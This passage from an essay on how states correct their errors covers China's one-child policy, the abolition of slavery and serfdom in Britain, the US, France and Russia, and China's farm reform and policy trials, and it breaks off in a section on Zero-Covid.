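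China's population was still growing because a very large generation was about to reach childbearing age. Deng Xiaoping's new government wanted fewer people so that it could meet its target for income per head by 2000. In *Just One Child* (2008), Greenhalgh describes how a few aerospace engineers took over population policy between 1978 and 1980. They were led by Song Jian, a missile scientist with access to computers and senior politicians. According to Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, a Western group that had predicted disaster if growth continued, and persuaded the leadership that limiting nearly everyone to one child was the only solution.

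A population projection starts with the number of people of each age and applies assumed birth and death rates year by year. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the inputs. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time. Song's group also decided that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less. The calculation showed that reaching this goal would require women to have close to one child each. It could not show whether the goal was right or how reaching it would affect farming families, and rural parents resisted.

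Liang Zhongtang, who later wrote a history of the policy, told key meetings that many rural families would find a single child unthinkable. He lost the argument, but the leaders had heard at least one person identify the error before the policy began. Whyte and his co-authors point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, so Song may have supplied a scientific justification for what they wanted anyway. Later research suggested that two children, with a long gap between them, could have brought fertility close to the level at which a population replaces itself.

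### Enforcement, retreat and return

The party announced the policy in an open letter to its members in September 1980. White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, a textbook chapter on China's population policy, explains how officials enforced it. Couples needed a permit to have a child. Women had regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed those with unplanned pregnancies to abort at once. In the cities, a couple who had a second child could lose their jobs. In the countryside, where people had no pensions and daughters usually joined their husbands' families, parents relied on a son to support them in old age. Some killed newborn girls so they could try again for a boy. Some villagers beat or killed members of the birth control teams.

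The government responded with a sterilization campaign. In 1983 doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices, in a year with about 21 million births. Relative to population, China had about 1.5 times as many sterilizations that year as India had in the worst year of the Emergency.

In 1984 the leaders, fearing that they would lose control of the countryside, began to let rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second. Peasants won this correction about four years after the policy began, without the help of votes or newspapers. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, a more conservative leadership partly reversed it by tightening enforcement and running another campaign. An official who missed his birth target could now lose a promotion even if his district had done well in everything else.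 China was weak at preventing large errors, as one would expect of an autocracy.

### How many births did it prevent?

Chinese officials credited the policy with preventing 400 million births and used this figure to justify keeping it. Whyte and his co-authors traced the figure to an official study that fitted a straight line to China's slowly falling birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. This projection exceeded actual births by 338 million. Officials later raised the number and counted from 1980, although much of the fall in birth rates had happened in the 1970s. In sixteen countries whose birth rates had been similar to China's in 1970, the average fell to 22 per thousand by 1998 without compulsory limits, while the study's projection for China was 28.

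Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, instead compared China with a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match China's fertility, income, schooling and life expectancy before each policy began. They estimated each policy's effect from the gap that opened afterwards between the real and synthetic countries. They found a large effect for the 1973 limits and a much smaller one for the one-child policy.

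The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagrees. In his *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, he argues that without birth limits China would have well over half a billion more people, and that the supposedly objective method involved subjective choices. Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) reports that he had accused colleagues of bias and that they had accused him of it in return.

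Goodkind and his critics disagree partly because they count different things. Goodkind estimates the effect of every compulsory limit since 1970, including the children that people who were never born would have had. His critics mostly ask what the one-child rule added after 1980. Coercion may have prevented a great many births in the 1970s, and the harsher rule that followed may have prevented few more. The fertility rate supports this reading, since it rose again after 1980 despite the campaign of 1983 and did not fall steadily until the end of the decade. South Korea and Taiwan, both dictatorships in the 1970s, also reached very low fertility through economic growth and largely voluntary programmes, so an autocracy did not have to coerce people as China did.

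### Why reversal took thirty-five years

By 2000 Chinese fertility was well below the level needed to replace the population. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, recount that scholars from leading institutions formed a group in 2001 to study the consequences. In 2004 and 2009 the group appealed to the leadership to relax the policy, and in 2015 it appealed to them to end it. Wang and Gu belonged to the group, so they are not neutral when they write that the change came at least a decade late. But the basic facts support them, since the government made its first national concession nine years after the first appeal.

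The officials who enforced the birth limit also supplied the fertility figures. Taipei Times (2026) reports in an opinion article that the 2000 census showed a fertility rate of 1.22, which officials revised to 1.8. In 2007 a spokesman for the family planning commission conceded that a rate of 1.2 would make its policies unnecessary. Some upward revision was reasonable, because village officials had been hiding births to meet their targets. Enforcement had therefore made it hard to know how many children people were having, and the commission, whose existence was at stake, could settle the doubt in its own favour. Local governments also had a reason to continue the policy, since they collected the fines from parents who broke the limit.

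Critics could address the leaders, but within limits. The 2004 appeal asked for a gradual move to two children, not an end to birth control. Demographers could warn about ageing and a shortage of workers, but organizing the women whom officials had forced to abort was much riskier. Despite censorship, photographs of Feng Jianmei beside the body of her seven-month fetus, after a forced abortion, spread across the Chinese internet in 2012. But no opposition party could use them as the Janata Party had used the camps. Many citizens had also accepted the official view that overpopulation caused most of China's problems, so there might have been some delay even with a freer press.

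China's leaders also had a personal stake in the policy. Wang and colleagues write that some had made population control part of their claim to rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Two-Child Policy* likewise attributes the delay partly to what senior officials believed the policy had achieved. Ending the policy would have meant asking what the abortions and sterilizations had been for. In India, by contrast, the politicians who stopped the drive had spent much of the Emergency in prison and lost nothing by condemning it.

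The order of events suggests that the bureaucracy mattered. In March 2013 the government merged the family planning commission with the health ministry. Eight months later it allowed two children to couples in which either partner was an only child. More than 11 million couples qualified, but only 1.7 million had applied by August 2015, and the feared baby boom had not come. Years earlier, a study in Jiangsu province had found that couples were having few children more by choice than because of the limits. In October 2015 the government announced that every couple could have two children from 2016.

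### What each country corrected

Both programmes used methods that worked against their leaders' own goals. India's leaders wanted smaller families, but the drive made family planning hated. In *India's Population Policy*, Gulhati, a World Bank economist writing in a personal capacity, called the drive a "brief flirtation" with coercion that had badly set back the whole programme. China's leaders wanted prosperity but got a rapidly ageing population and a surplus of 20 to 40 million men. They eventually recognized the danger of too few births and so changed the limit.

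The error of value was the belief that the state could override people's consent to what happened to their own bodies. India's voters rejected this belief when officials used force on men, and the inquiry put the abuses on record. India did much less about the pressure on poor women. China has had no comparable inquiry, and its government still called birth control a basic state policy when it announced the two-child rule. It raised the limit to three in 2021 and has since tried to persuade couples to have more children, so far without success. Thornton reports in *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* that China's population shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running.

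## Ending slavery and serfdom in parliaments and autocracies

India's voters could end forced sterilization because many of its victims had the vote. Enslaved people and serfs could not vote, and for generations most of the people who ruled them saw nothing wrong with bondage. Slavery and serfdom are therefore the main test of how states correct an error of value, and pluralist states did not always do better. Russia's tsar freed about 23 million serfs by decree in 1861. The United States, where most white men could vote, freed its four million enslaved people only in 1865, after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

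| | Who could criticize | Who could vote | From organized criticism to final abolition | Main costs of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Most people at home, through the press, meetings and petitions | A small minority of men; after 1832, about one man in five | 1787–1838 (51 years) | £20 million to owners; four more years of unpaid labour |
| United States | Free people in the North; critics in the South risked prison or a mob | Most white men by the 1830s | 1775–1865 (90 years) | Civil war |
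| France | Varied with the regime; Napoleon censored the press | Most men in 1792; about 250,000 rich men by the 1840s | 1788–1848 (60 years), with abolition from 1794 to 1802 | War in the Caribbean; payments to owners |
| Russia | Almost nobody in print until late 1857 | Nobody, in national affairs | No legal campaign; 71 years after a famous book of 1790 | Peasants' payments for land until 1907; armed repression |

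The dates give only a rough comparison. The American count starts with a small society in Philadelphia, and starting from the national society of 1833 would cut it to 32 years. In Russia nobody could found such a society, and the state exiled Alexander Radishchev to Siberia for writing the 1790 book.

### Britain

In 1787, British campaigners formed their first national committee to end the trade in enslaved Africans. Planters and merchants had many allies in Parliament, some of whom sat for "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a patron could control the seat. But people without a vote could still sign a petition, and members of parliament came to accept this right for all British subjects, whatever their sex, race, property or ability to read (Huzzey and Miller, 2020, *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*). *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*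 (Huzzey) follows the campaign in the port of Plymouth, where donors included a maidservant from a nearby village who gave a few shillings. The local committee used a description of the slave ship *Brookes* from parliamentary hearings to make a diagram of captives packed between the decks, which became the movement's best-known image.

In 1792, 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade (Oldfield 1998, *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery*). The Commons voted for gradual abolition that year, but the Lords postponed it, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. British Heritage, a popular magazine, notes that 163 members had voted against abolition in 1791, but that very few dared to defend the trade on moral grounds even in the early debates. Opponents talked about property and the plantations instead, so the delay is hard to blame on a lack of moral argument.

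The 1807 act left about 700,000 people enslaved in the British West Indies. Campaigners had expected owners to treat them better once they could no longer buy replacements from Africa (Baker 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). Their treatment did not improve, and in 1823 the campaigners began pressing for gradual emancipation. Enslaved people were also petitioning colonial magistrates, and when the case files reached London, abolitionists quoted from them. Over Christmas 1831 about 60,000 people revolted in Jamaica. The colonial authorities put the revolt down so brutally that some members of the Commons called for immediate emancipation to prevent more bloodshed.

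The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished most of the rotten boroughs, and at the next election voters chose more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition. A magazine of July 1833, digitized by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, counted nearly 1.25 million signatures on petitions against colonial slavery, compared with 18,239 on petitions against the taxes on imported grain.

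Parliament passed the abolition act that August. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's spending that year, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. The owners received roughly £25 for each of the more than 800,000 people to be freed. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the money as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Parliament also required adults to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, but the system ended early, in 1838.

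Planters dominated the colonies' elected assemblies, which would not have abolished slavery if London had left the matter to them. Parliament could overrule the assemblies because the empire was centralized. Britain's correction therefore depended on both free criticism at home and a central authority strong enough to override local self-government.

### The United States and the gag rule

American abolitionists could not appeal to such an authority. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders extra representation for the people they held as property. Each state also had two senators regardless of its size. An amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the states, and in 1860 fifteen of the thirty-three allowed slavery. If all fifteen had stayed opposed, ratifying an amendment to abolish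 slavery would have required forty-five free states, making a Union of sixty.

Elected governments did act against slavery where few voters owned slaves. Between 1777 and 1804 every northern state either abolished slavery or began to, usually by freeing children born after a certain date once they grew up. The southern states had the same kind of elections but a far larger stake in slavery, and none began abolition before the Civil War.

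In the 1830s opponents of slavery sent Congress tens of thousands of petitions. In May 1836 the House adopted the "gag rule", voting 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery unread, with "no further action whatever". Former president John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, objected that the rule violated the Constitution. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, he also believed that enslaved people had the right to petition. The three-fifths clause gave the slave states about 25 extra seats at the time, but this doesn't fully explain the vote, because northern Democrats also supported the rule. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*, they thought the petitions were inflammatory and threatened the Union.

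The rule seems to have strengthened the movement it was meant to quiet. *When Canvassers Became Activists* (Carpenter and Moore, 2014) examined more than 8,500 antislavery petitions sent to Congress between 1833 and 1845. Women circulated many more petitions after the gag, and those they carried from door to door gathered at least 50 per cent more signatures than men's petitions for the same cause in the same places. Women could not vote, so petitioning was nearly their only way to take part in national politics, and many took the rule as an insult. The gag was probably not the only cause of the increase, because the sisters Angelina and Sarah Grimké, who urged women to canvass, began their public lectures at about the same time.

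Open criticism thus spread the moral argument even though the voting rules protected owners. In 1844 enough northern Democrats changed sides for the House to drop the gag rule, by 108 to 80. But slavery kept growing. Congress admitted Texas as a slave state in 1845, and in 1850 it passed a harsher law for returning people who had escaped. The enslaved population rose from about two million in 1830 to nearly four million in 1860.

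The argument against slavery also persuaded few white southerners, whose states banned antislavery writing and whose postmasters refused to deliver it. This might show how much free speech mattered, but white southerners also had more to lose from being persuaded. In Russia, many educated officials turned against serfdom despite censorship, so a ruling class could hear the case without a free press, though a free press reached far more people.

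The election of 1860 led to abolition in a way few voters intended. Abraham Lincoln won with almost no southern votes, promising to stop slavery from spreading but to leave it alone where it existed. Eleven states left the Union anyway. Their departure removed most of the votes that could have blocked an amendment, and the war gave the government a military reason to free people who were already fleeing to its lines. About 180,000 Black men fought for the Union. Northern voters kept Lincoln in office in 1864, so elections helped end slavery, but only after the constitutional bargain had broken down.

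### France: abolition, restoration, abolition

France abolished slavery twice, both times during a revolution. Opponents of slavery founded a society in Paris in 1788, but the first revolutionary assemblies protected colonial property. In August 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which was France's richest colony. By 1793 Britain and Spain were fighting France for the territory, and the French commissioners there proclaimed freedom, largely to win the rebels over as soldiers. In February 1794 the National Convention, an elected assembly, extended abolition to all the colonies and paid the owners nothing. The Convention's members by then included Jean-Baptiste Belley, who had been enslaved.

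Napoleon Bonaparte reversed France's 1794 abolition of slavery. In 1802 he kept slavery in the colonies where abolition had never taken effect, and his troops re-enslaved people in Guadeloupe. His army failed to do the same in Saint-Domingue, which declared independence as Haiti in 1804. Slavery continued in France's other colonies until 1848. The parliament of the 1840s, elected by rich men, debated the subject for years but passed only minor reforms. After a revolution brought down the monarchy in 1848, an unelected provisional government abolished slavery by decree.

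Napoleon's decision is the clearest example of an autocrat bringing back an error that an assembly had corrected. Until 1801, Russia's rulers did something similar by giving state peasants, who were legally freer, to nobles as serfs. In the 1930s Stalin's government tied peasants to collective farms by denying them the internal passports they needed to leave, and some peasants called this a second serfdom. Still, autocrats do not always restore bondage. Napoleon's nephew made himself emperor in 1852 and took away the colonies' seats in parliament, but he did not bring back slavery.

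### Why the tsar acted

Russian rulers had known for decades that serfdom was a problem. Alexander I considered ending it around 1820. In 1842, Nicholas I privately told his State Council that serfdom was an evil, but that changing it then would be a greater one.

No one could formally veto a tsar's reforms, but the tsars depended on nobles who owned serfs, and some of those nobles were willing to kill a tsar who threatened their interests. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) points out that Paul I died in a palace coup in 1801, partly because he had angered the nobility by setting a minimum allotment of land for serfs. Later tsars made only partial reforms, mostly at the western edge of the empire.

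Then Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–1856 to a coalition that included Britain and France. The defeat convinced the government that the country had fallen behind, and conscription and rumours of freedom had set off new peasant unrest. Nicholas had died during the war, and in 1856 his son, Alexander II, warned the nobles of Moscow that serfdom would end "from below" if the state did not abolish it first. Finkel and colleagues report that his private reactions to his advisers' papers show the same fear of revolt, so he was not saying this only to frighten the nobles.

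Alexander II acted mainly to keep Russia strong and his dynasty safe. He treated serfdom as a poor means to those ends, and the serfs' claim to freedom seems to have mattered less to him. Much of the pressure for reform came from rival states, and no election or newspaper in Russia could have supplied it. The regime still deserves some credit, because the victors of the Crimean War did not demand emancipation and Alexander could have chosen repression.

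The reform took five years to prepare, and its terms favoured the nobles. Serfs gained personal freedom at once and at no charge, but they had to pay for land. The state lent them most of the price, and their villages were to repay it over 49 years. Until a sale went through, a charter for each estate set how much land the former serfs could use and what dues they owed. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863.

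Many peasants had expected to get the land for free, and they refused to work or pay. Finkel and colleagues counted disturbances in a chronicle that Soviet historians compiled from the archives. Refusals by serfs and former serfs were about eight times as frequent in 1861–1862 as in the previous decade, while refusals by peasants on state and royal land did not rise. Officials were reporting to the tsar more often in those years, which could inflate the count, but it would have done so for both groups. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. Alexander had freed the serfs partly to prevent a revolt, but because they had no say in the terms, the reform provoked thousands of small revolts in the short run.

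### What emancipation did for Russia

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, found that provinces with many serfs had lagged behind the others and partly caught up after emancipation in 1861. The serf share of the rural population ranged from 0.1 per cent in one province to 83 per cent in another. The provinces with the most serfs pulled away furthest from their earlier trends, as would be expected if emancipation mattered.

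Markevich and Zhuravskaya's 2017 draft estimates that, in an average province, abolition raised industrial output by 48 per cent and the grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5 per cent, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 39 years. It also estimates that army recruits from former private estates were 1.35 centimetres taller if they were born after emancipation, which suggests that small children were eating better. By the draft's calculation, Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer by 1913 if it had freed its serfs in 1820, but that figure relies on several strong assumptions. All the estimates assume that provinces with many serfs would otherwise have continued on their old paths. This is uncertain because Russia was also building railways and reforming its courts in those years.

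They argue that extra work brought a serf little benefit, because a landlord who saw a household produce more could demand more from it the next year. Emancipation fixed these dues. Consistent with this explanation, harvests improved only in provinces where landlords had previously been unable to commit to stable dues. The later land reform cancelled nearly half the gain, because it strengthened village communes that periodically redistributed the fields, and a family had little reason to improve land it might lose.

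Serfdom could hold the country back and still be profitable for the nobles who owned serfs, so a ruler concerned with national power had a reason to end it that his nobles lacked. But such a motive doesn't protect people whose bondage benefits the state. Markevich and Zhuravskaya note that output per person in the American South fell sharply after abolition, partly because freed people chose to work fewer hours.

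### Moral argument and economic interest

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer suited British capitalism. On this view, the West Indian colonies were in decline, manufacturers wanted cheaper sugar than the colonies' protected planters supplied, and the moral campaign succeeded because the planters opposing it were losing power. If he was right, the petitions are poor evidence that open criticism corrects errors of value.

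Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. Huzzey writes that historians have more recently favoured social and cultural explanations for the acts of 1807 and 1833 over economic ones. The compensation also counts against a purely economic account, since taxpayers would probably not have had to spend £20 million to buy out an institution that was worthless. British consumers then paid more for sugar as West Indian output fell.

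Self-interest nevertheless strongly influenced when abolition passed and on what terms. Public opinion was strongly against the slave trade by 1792, fifteen years before the ban. In 1814 petitioners asked the government to stop France from reviving its own trade. Huzzey observes that even Caribbean slave-owners could support that demand, which would restrict their French competitors without hurting their own business.

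The price of buying out slave owners also helps explain why Britain avoided a war and the United States did not. In 1860 American owners valued the people they held at about $3 billion, roughly fifty times the federal government's annual spending. But money was not the only obstacle, since Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people in 1860, turned down Lincoln's wartime plan to pay for their freedom. Moral argument could persuade voters to bear a moderate cost to help strangers, as in Britain, but it had much less effect on voters who owned enslaved people or lived among the owners.

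### People without a vote

A defender of pluralism can argue that American slavery shows what happens without pluralism. By 1860 most people in South Carolina and Mississippi were enslaved. They could not vote, organize or publish, and even white critics of slavery were in danger there. Although white men could vote, these states were autocracies for most of their inhabitants.

That is a fair description but a weak defence of pluralism. If elections that exclude the victims don't count as pluralism, then by definition pluralism can never fail them. No state of the period let everyone vote, and many white men who did have free speech and fair elections used them to keep slavery. Elected politicians negotiated the constitution that protected slave owners, sharing out vetoes so that no region could dominate another. Those vetoes protected the slave states from the majority but did nothing for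 the people enslaved there. Elections alone did not help people who couldn't vote, much as a minority can starve in a democracy when its deaths have no political consequences for the government.

People in bondage had other ways to exert pressure. They revolted in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue, and many deserted the plantations during the American Civil War. They suffered terribly for their resistance, but it helped bring change under elected and unelected governments alike, usually when war or a divided ruling class had already weakened the state.

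Events after the Civil War are better evidence of what a vote was worth. From 1867 Black men in the South could vote, and they helped elect governments that set up public schools and repealed many of the laws designed to force them back onto the plantations. White southerners overthrew these governments with violence and fraud, and later wrote new state constitutions to stop Black people from voting. Mississippi adopted its constitution in 1890, and by 1892 only about 6 per cent of its Black men of voting age were registered. Southern states also leased prisoners, most of them Black, to private companies as forced labour. Congress did not effectively protect Black voters in the South again until 1965.

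## China since 1978: a one-party state that learned, and its limits

China's farm reform is the strongest evidence that an autocracy can correct a large error of its own. Between 1979 and 1984, the Communist Party handed nearly all the country's collective farmland back to individual households to manage, reversing a policy it had enforced for more than twenty years. The change was even larger in scale than Alexander II's freeing of Russia's serfs and, unlike that reform, did not follow a lost war. No opposition party or free press forced the Party to act, and it stayed in power.

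The party was slow, though. The famine of 1959–1961 had discredited collective farming almost two decades earlier, and some regions let households farm separately in the early 1960s. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, recounts that the party banned the practice and severely punished the officials and peasants who had taken part. It reconsidered only after Mao died in September 1976, and his death does not count as the party correcting itself. But the party still had to find a way out of collective farming after he died, because his first successor, Hua Guofeng, kept the communes.

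### From banned trial to national policy

On a collective farm, a team of neighbouring households worked the land together and divided the income by work points. *Crossing the River While Feeling the Rocks* (Bruce and Li, 2009) reports that the teams were hard to supervise and that workers ended up with the same points however well they had worked. Unger's *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour* draws on interviews with emigrants in Hong Kong in the 1970s, many of whom had valued the teams because they supported sick members and organized irrigation. But villagers lost enthusiasm when Mao's radical allies ordered the teams to replace profitable crops with cheap grain and stopped families from raising extra pigs and chickens.

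Under a household contract, a family farmed its own plot, sold a fixed quota to the state at a fixed price, and kept or sold whatever else it grew. Farmers in a few hungry hamlets in Anhui and Guizhou provinces began doing this secretly in 1978 and 1979. The practice was illegal under the 1978 constitution. The party meeting of December 1978, which official histories treat as the start of reform, also banned it, and the party's main newspaper printed threats against anyone who tried it. Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, kept quiet until the results were known.

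Two provincial leaders, Wan Li in Anhui and Zhao Ziyang in Sichuan, allowed trials of household contracts in a few counties in 1979. In one of Wan's counties, about 17 per cent of rural households took part. Good harvests gave both men evidence to show hostile colleagues in Beijing, and in late 1980 the central government let other regions try the contracts. It also promoted Zhao to premier and Wan to vice-premier. About 45 per cent of rural households had contracts in 1981, 80 per cent in 1982 and 99 per cent in 1984.

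In 1983 Unger interviewed 28 emigrants who had recently visited their home villages, in eleven provinces. In 24 of the villages, officials far above the village had ordered the change to the new system. In two others officials had let the villagers choose, and only two villages had changed over on their own initiative. By his account, provincial leaders who had lived through repeated purges were watching one another, and they switched once it looked like the loyal thing to do. Bruce and Li write instead that the system spread "like wildfire" and that local communities largely carried it out themselves. Unger's sample is small, but his account fits the speed of the change.

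If he is right, household farming spread much as the communes had in 1958, because officials were anxious not to be left behind. But some counties had tried household farming first, so in 1980 anyone could compare them with their neighbours. The communes had taken in nearly every village within months, which left almost nothing to compare them with.

### What the contracts did for harvests

China's crop output rose by 42 per cent between 1978 and 1984, and the grain harvest grew from 305 million tons to 407 million. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, Lin (1992) used provincial data to separate the causes and attributed about half of the growth to the end of collective farming. That would mean it raised crop output by roughly a fifth in six years. Bruce and Li report that most studies attribute between 50 and 85 per cent of the growth to it.

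Two other changes helped. The state raised the prices it paid for major crops by an average of 22 per cent in 1979, and farmers were using more fertilizer and other modern inputs, an increase that Gao (2017) traces back to the early 1960s. Unger thinks higher prices explain much of the 67 per cent rise in villagers' real incomes between 1978 and 1982, whereas Bruce and Li say prices had surprisingly little effect on production. Both can be right, because farmers earn more from the same harvest when prices rise.

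Unger estimated that about three-quarters of households in the villages he studied favoured the change. It worried old people without close relatives, families with many dependants and households headed by women, because the teams had given weaker workers lighter jobs. Many women lost an income of their own when they began working under the male head of the family.

Villagers later corrected part of the new system themselves. Families grew and shrank, so villagers met every few years to redistribute the land equally per person. The national government prohibited this in 1993 and again, more strictly, in 1998. In a 2008 survey of 476 village groups in Anhui, 95 per cent had redistributed land at least once since 1984.

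### How a province could try what Beijing had banned

Xu calls China's system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". The central government appoints and promotes regional officials, who run most of the economy in their own regions. Officials whose regions grew faster were more likely to be promoted, so they had a reason to look for policies that worked. If an official's experiment failed, the damage mostly stayed in that region.

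The Soviet Union was also a one-party state, but it could not experiment in this way. Separate ministries in Moscow controlled farm machinery, fertilizer, grain and rural construction, so no region could try household farming unless all those ministries cooperated. When Mikhail Gorbachev offered farmers long leases in 1989, crops went to waste because farms, storage depots and transport did not work together. China's advantage therefore came from how it organized its administration, and other autocracies do not necessarily have it.

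Regional trials also let reformers avoid a fight they would have lost. In 1979 officials in the southern province of Guangdong proposed zones where foreign companies could rent land and build factories for export. Opponents called this selling the nation, and the plan was also unconstitutional. As a compromise, the central government approved small trials in four remote cities. It added fourteen cities in 1984, and by 2005 such zones produced 93 per cent of China's exports.

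The party made this approach routine in the 1980s and 1990s. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls it "experimentation under hierarchy". A central ministry issues guidelines and usually chooses the provinces, which then pick counties or cities for the trial. Each local government publishes its own plan. The ministry watches the results, often adds more sites in waves, and then either adopts the policy nationally or lets it lapse. Ministries rarely cancel a failed trial openly, so they can drop a bad policy without admitting the mistake.

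Heilmann credits the central government with a large part in managing reform. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, object that farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials started many of the most important reforms. They find that changes from below were correlated with faster productivity growth, and changes from above with faster capital accumulation. These correlations don't establish cause, but the history of household farming supports their view that the ideas came from below. In 1979 the central leaders contributed mainly by not punishing Wan and Zhao for breaking the rules.

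### What Beijing learned from 633 trials

Competition for promotion had also led officials to report false harvest figures in 1958, so officials might be expected to exaggerate the results of trials too. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, looked for signs of this. They used 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 to identify 633 trials run by central ministries, on subjects from carbon trading to crop insurance. About 54 per cent of the trials led to a national policy.

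China's planning commission told ministries to choose trial sites that were representative of the country. Yet in 81 per cent of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. Ambition explains some of this. Leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from one. Personal connections also mattered. When a new minister took office, the provinces where he had worked received about 29 per cent more of his ministry's trials. Ministries also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, where a policy would have been tested most severely.

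Local leaders then helped their trials by spending about 5 per cent more than usual in the policy area being tested, and the most ambitious leaders increased spending the most. When the policy became national, other local governments did not spend extra on it.

A careful central government could have allowed for all this, so Wang and Yang tested whether it did. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on their terrain and on national interest rates. A county could therefore receive a windfall during a trial for reasons unrelated to the policy. When a county's land revenue doubled for such reasons, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Officials in Beijing apparently credited the policy with the effects of the windfall.

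On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the trial sites than inside them. If a trial seemed to add one percentage point to a county's growth, the central government should have expected about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Places that resembled the trial sites also gained more than others from the national policies, so the bias favoured richer regions.

One trial shows how a biased choice of test sites can mislead. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties gained greater control over their own finances. The first to join were relatively rich, and the change made them grow faster. Poorer counties joined later and did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the policy to every county would have produced no net gain, and the government ended the trial in 2015 without doing so. The central government avoided a mistake because it kept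 testing until the trial included poorer counties.

Wang and Yang's findings weaken the idea that competition for promotion gives rulers honest information. Officials no longer had to falsify harvest figures to impress Beijing, but they could make a policy look better by choosing where to test it and how much effort to put into the trial. The findings do not show that China would have done better without trials, a comparison Wang and Yang do not attempt. A trial that overstates a policy's benefits may still expose a disaster.

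### Fewer trials under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Central ministries started 76 new policy trials in 2013, the most in any year, and by 2020 the annual number had fallen by nearly half. Wang and Yang trace part of the decline to ministries that took control of their local staff and budgets from local governments, and so became more like the Soviet ministries.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an experiment. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* explains that some mean trials that higher authorities start, while others think the authorities only select local ideas that have already succeeded. Wang and Yang count only trials that the central government endorsed, so their figures could miss a shift towards purely local trials.

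*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traces 115,679 policies through 3.7 million central and local government documents. Between 2004 and 2020, 82 per cent of the policies that city governments listed as their own work had begun locally. But policymaking became more centralized after 2013, as the share of policies that came from the top rose by 40 per cent and local governments became more than twice as likely to copy the details of central policies.

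Officials were responding to a change in what the party rewarded. In a 2026 summary of the research, Luo and colleagues report that before 2013, officials who were one standard deviation more innovative than average were about 8 per cent more likely to be promoted. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar advantage.

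Centralization helped ideas spread, because officials who had been reluctant to copy rivals for the same promotion were willing to adopt an idea that came from Beijing. But central industrial policies suited local conditions less well, and some provinces with little wind built unprofitable wind farms. Luo and colleagues roughly estimate that the costs of centralization were more than four times its benefits. They measure industrial growth, so the estimate leaves out any gains in areas such as national security.

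Local governments still experiment. Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* describes a newer pattern in which the central government first publishes a document setting the direction, and local governments then design policies within it and report back. That may still be a good way to improve a policy Beijing has already chosen, but in 1979 Wan Li was testing a policy that Beijing had forbidden.

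### Zero-Covid

Chinese authorities suppressed an early warning about Covid. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group about patients with a disease that looked like SARS. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information. Leaders in Beijing knew about the outbreak by 7 January, when Xi has said he gave instructions about it. But officials did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

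The government then sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. When Li died of Covid in February, the public was so angry that the central government sent investigators, and the police withdrew their reprimand. By April the government had nearly eliminated the virus in China. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2021 that deaths in Wuhan were 56 per cent above the expected level in the first three months of 2020, while deaths in China outside the surrounding province were slightly below it. For the next two years, mass testing, quarantine and closed borders kept deaths very low and let most people live fairly normally.

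The Omicron variant, identified in November 2021, spread too easily for restrictions to contain it without unbearable hardship. An outbreak in Hong Kong early in 2022 was a clear warning. It killed about 9,000 of the city's 7.4 million people, most of them elderly and not fully vaccinated. There was a good case for keeping restrictions until old people were better protected. But China's government put enormous effort into testing and far less into vaccinating them, and it did not approve the more effective foreign vaccines for general use. At the end of November 2022, only 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster.

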